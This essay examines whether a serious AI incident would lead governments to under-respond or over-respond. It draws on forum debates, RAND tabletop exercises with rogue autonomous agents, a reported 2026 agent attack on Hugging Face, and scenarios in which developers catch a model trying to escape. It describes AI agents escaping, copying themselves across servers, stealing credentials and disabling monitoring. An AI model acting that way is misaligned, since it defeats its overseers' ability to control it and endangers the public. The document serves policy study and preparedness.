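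Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, called the post's title too confident. He thought a disaster could delay or speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, and lc agreed that governments would probably handle the underlying problem badly even if they tried.

In a forecasting study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.10%. They said they would raise it to only 0.25% after a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Such disasters may hardly worry them, or they may have expected governments to respond strongly enough to prevent anything worse.

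### Confusion over the cause

People can only turn against AI if they believe AI was responsible. Donald Hobson, another commenter on lc's post, imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. In his scenario, some experts say an AI hacked the controls, while others suspect human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that an AI was responsible, but the disaster is no longer news and nobody knows which AI did it.

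The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was easier to trace because OpenAI had kept records of what its agents did. An agent running on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, might leave no such records with any company.

Blame is also hard to assign when several companies' products are involved. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a hacker from China who allegedly used tools based on Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. A politician could blame the hacker, the Chinese developers, Anthropic or the banks, and the remedy would differ in each case.

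Any forecast depends heavily on whether people can tell that AI caused the disaster. One participant in these debates put the chance of a year-long halt to all seriously dangerous AI work at more than 50% if AI suddenly killed a million people in or near the developed world and everyone could see that AI was the cause. Suppose the chance is 50% when the cause is clear and 10% when it is disputed, and that the cause is clear in 30% of such disasters. The overall chance of a halt is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. Two people who agree about how angry the public would be could still make very different forecasts if they disagree about how likely the cause is to be clear.

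Even an obvious culprit might limit the response, because the public may be satisfied once one careless company has been punished. lc expected the company responsible to at least close its AI research. That would be enough if the company's own practices were at fault, as regulators judged in Cruise's case, but too little if rival models had the same fault. Jackson Wagner, who also replied to the post, feared that governments would stop the most advanced projects and that others would then start in secret or abroad. Powerful AI would arrive later, but less careful people might build it.

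### Blame on misuse and a race to build defences

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the campaign by Bensinger's institute for a halt, doubt that a disaster would turn people against the most dangerous kind of AI, a superintelligence far more capable than any person. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would not attack until it could win, so nobody would survive to learn from the attack. Any disaster that people survive must therefore come from a much weaker system, and AI companies could say that it had nothing to do with superintelligence.

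Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the solution is to build a smarter one.

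The argument holds only if there is little middle ground between an AI too weak to matter and one too strong to stop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fell in between, since they could cooperate on a large attack but people still stopped them. The public can learn something about stronger systems from an incident like that, even though weaker ones caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that many commentators treated the attack as a badly run security test, which is the kind of explanation the two had expected.

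They also predicted that people would get used to escape attempts, so that each would be less newsworthy than the last. They thought COVID-19 should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, since a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic, yet in August 2025 such research was continuing almost unhindered around the world. But they did not rule out a harsh response. The United States overthrew Iraq's government after the 2001 attacks, although Iraq had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a smaller AI disaster in the same way. By that reasoning, the size of the response depends less on the disaster than on what plans people already have.

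In a serious disaster, ministers trying to restore electricity or find hospital beds would also have little time to draft rules for AI companies, whose research might continue undisturbed. Some of the help would probably come from AI. Curi reports that most cybersecurity professionals see AI as the only workable defence against harmful uses of open-weight models.

Building defences is not necessarily an under-response, because pausing AI development might do more harm than good if better AI could find and remove rogue agents. But a government might treat the defences as a complete response and fail to address the source of the agents. An AI that protects a power grid does not stop a company's next model from escaping, and it is another powerful agent that somebody has to control.

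### Politicians whose own lives are at risk

Some campaigners think governments will act before any AI disaster, because AI threatens the people in power as well as everyone else. They argue that politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting, since they were unlikely to be among the victims. If politicians came to believe that a single AI incident could kill everybody, the campaigners expect they would treat the risk like the threat of war. The campaigners' favourite precedent is the atomic bomb, whose power governments understood before anyone had set one off.

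But the first governments to understand the atomic bomb hurried to build it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, could not agree on how to do it, and spent decades adding to their arsenals. Fear for their own lives gives leaders a reason to act, and if they have a rival, they may act by racing that rival. Personal danger does not always make leaders act quickly. Boris Johnson, Britain's prime minister, ordered a COVID-19 lockdown that the official inquiry later judged too late, and two weeks after ordering it he was in intensive care with the disease.

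### Developers who catch a model trying to escape

Developers will usually see the evidence before governments do. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, argued that a company might keep using a model after catching it trying to escape. In his scenario, the company's AI does most of its research. After the escape attempt, some staff want to switch the model off. Others say that it may have been imitating science fiction, that the attempt failed, and that competitors will overtake them if they switch it off. Because proof that a model was untrustworthy might not get it withdrawn, Shlegeris thought researchers should work on ways to use such a model safely.

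OpenAI did more in 2026 than this argument suggests. It deactivated one prototype and abandoned a training run, though it soon resumed frontier training. But its decision was easier than the one Shlegeris described, because it gave up some weeks of progress and kept its other models. A company that relied on one model for most of its research would have to give up nearly its whole workforce, and the arguments for continuing would sound much more convincing.

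### What AI companies expect

Curi reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for a public revolt after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

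The planners expected Democrats to gain power in November's elections and assumed they would move quickly to shut AI down. But the planners predicted that this demand for drastic action would produce a weak result, because members of Congress might not understand the technology, slowing data centre construction could damage a fragile economy, and nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A Democratic aide was more hopeful, and pointed out that the parties had worked together during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

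These companies have an interest in the outcome. According to Curi, their preparations consist mainly of educating members of Congress, and they hope to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, sees a pattern familiar from cybersecurity debates, in which experts call a catastrophe inevitable, assume the public will panic, and use the fear to promote a policy they already wanted. In 1996 RAND published an exercise in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. In the actual 2026 war with Iran, Lawson notes, cyberattacks were the least effective of Iran's responses.

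Thirty years of unfulfilled predictions are a good reason to distrust forecasts that give a date, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, since agents that choose and attack their own targets did not exist for most of that time. The forecast of public revolt deserves particular caution because companies that would lose from a shutdown have a strong incentive to describe people who support one as panicking.

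### Four rehearsals of a rogue-agent attack

Unlike the forum debates, RAND's exercises show what people with government experience chose when given the problem. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each took about two hours and required no preparation. The 50 participants were 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played senior members of the National Security Council, who had to recommend a response to the president.

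In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories for reasons nobody understands.

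All four groups hesitated because they didn't know who had launched the attack. Players considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. The United States could hardly do both at once. The hesitation was sensible, because a wrong guess could have started a war or let the agents escape. But uncertainty about the attacker is a poor reason to delay the measures that players found worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

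Players were much less hesitant about the idea of a shutdown. Every group wanted to switch off machines that might be infected and isolate critical infrastructure from the attack. But they doubted that the government could do it. They also did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so for lack of anything better they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. When they asked how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, nobody could tell them.

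Fear of another attack pushed players towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. This is the closest the exercises come to showing how fear could cause over-response, though the players' choices may have been reasonable. The attack had killed 26 people and might soon have recurred, so waiting for certainty could have been worse than causing an unnecessary outage.

In the second turn, all the groups wanted to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which was the most drastic suggestion. Smith and colleagues list the pulse weapons as a product of brainstorming, not as a recommendation to the president. By then the players knew that the agents had spread worldwide, so the suggestion was not a hasty reaction to the first report.

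Every group worried about foreign rivals. Players wanted ways to deter other governments from exploiting the crisis, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue agents. Some in each group also wanted AI research to continue during the attack, because they thought only AI could defend against it. These views support the prediction of a race to build defences, and they come from people who were not arguing about warning shots.

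### Why the players' choices are weak evidence

The players switched off imaginary power stations, so they faced no complaints from hospitals, no lawyers from cloud providers and no inquiry afterwards. According to the under-response thesis, these pressures stop officials from acting, so an exercise without them will make shutdowns look easier than they are.

The exercises also did not simulate a frightened public. Only two of the four groups chose to discuss how people would react. They worried about panic and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, which might help contain the agents or might wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The exercises therefore provide little evidence about whether public fear would push officials to do too much.

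The design also influenced the players' choices, because RAND's scenario had the government already considering military options and the shutdown of digital systems, so players did not have to think of these themselves. Smith and colleagues summarise the discussion but do not count how many players favoured each measure. In one group of 12, nine were junior analysts and only one had government experience. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction.

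*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another exercise, about the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could roughly match people at any intellectual task. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Beliefs about a rival can evidently produce haste even when nobody has died. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports proposals for better disease surveillance, more intelligence work, and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, which are mostly ways of watching for the threat and preparing for it.

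The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, held a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The institute's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which draws on the exercise, urged governments to start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but described its findings as preliminary.

An exercise could test officials for probability neglect by giving different groups the same attack and changing only the odds that the agents would strike again. RAND plans other variations, with new runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly or may have response plans ready.

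### Emergency plans without a trigger

Real officials would have little more guidance than the players did. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Governments and companies also did not agree on the best warning signs, and detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring. California's Senate Bill 53 has since filled part of the gap. The law includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of advanced AI should report, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025).

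After an incident is reported, someone still has to decide what to do. One possible trigger for an emergency response is the amount of damage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of China's disaster-relief plan. That works as a definition of a disaster, but it would be a bad trigger if officials waited for the deaths to occur. An agent that had quietly copied itself to 10,000 servers might not have hurt anyone yet, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail once an AI controls substantial resources. A better trigger would include signs such as unexplained copies, stolen credentials or disabled monitoring.

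Without a threshold agreed beforehand, officials could under-respond or over-respond. They can argue for weeks about whether an incident is serious enough to act on, or they can base their decision on the most frightening news report.

### Predictions that a real incident could test

The two theses predict different relationships between the response and the evidence, but the size of a shutdown would not show which was right.

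| What to watch | Under-response thesis | Over-response thesis |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Companies and officials put off even cheap measures while they argue about the cause | Officials order costly measures before finding out whether cheap ones have worked |
| Reach of a shutdown | It leaves out systems known to be infected because important customers need them | It includes systems with no known link to the agents |
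| Public pressure | Complaints about the outage soon drown out fear of the agents | Demands for wider measures continue despite the outage |
| Ending the measures | Officials restore services before anyone has checked for surviving copies | Restrictions remain after investigators have ruled out the danger |
| A year later | Rules on audits and reporting have stalled | Bans cover models that pose little risk |

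The second row is probably the most useful, because investigators could find out fairly quickly which systems the agents had reached. Public pressure is harder to interpret, because loud complaints about an outage would support the under-response thesis only if officials gave in to them while the danger remained.

A government could also over-respond and under-respond to the same incident, for example by suspending an unrelated service while leaving an infected cloud region running because banks depend on it. Counting that response as evidence for either thesis would hide the fact that it was misdirected.

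A fair test would also need someone independent to record, during the incident, experts' estimates of the danger and of the cost of each measure.
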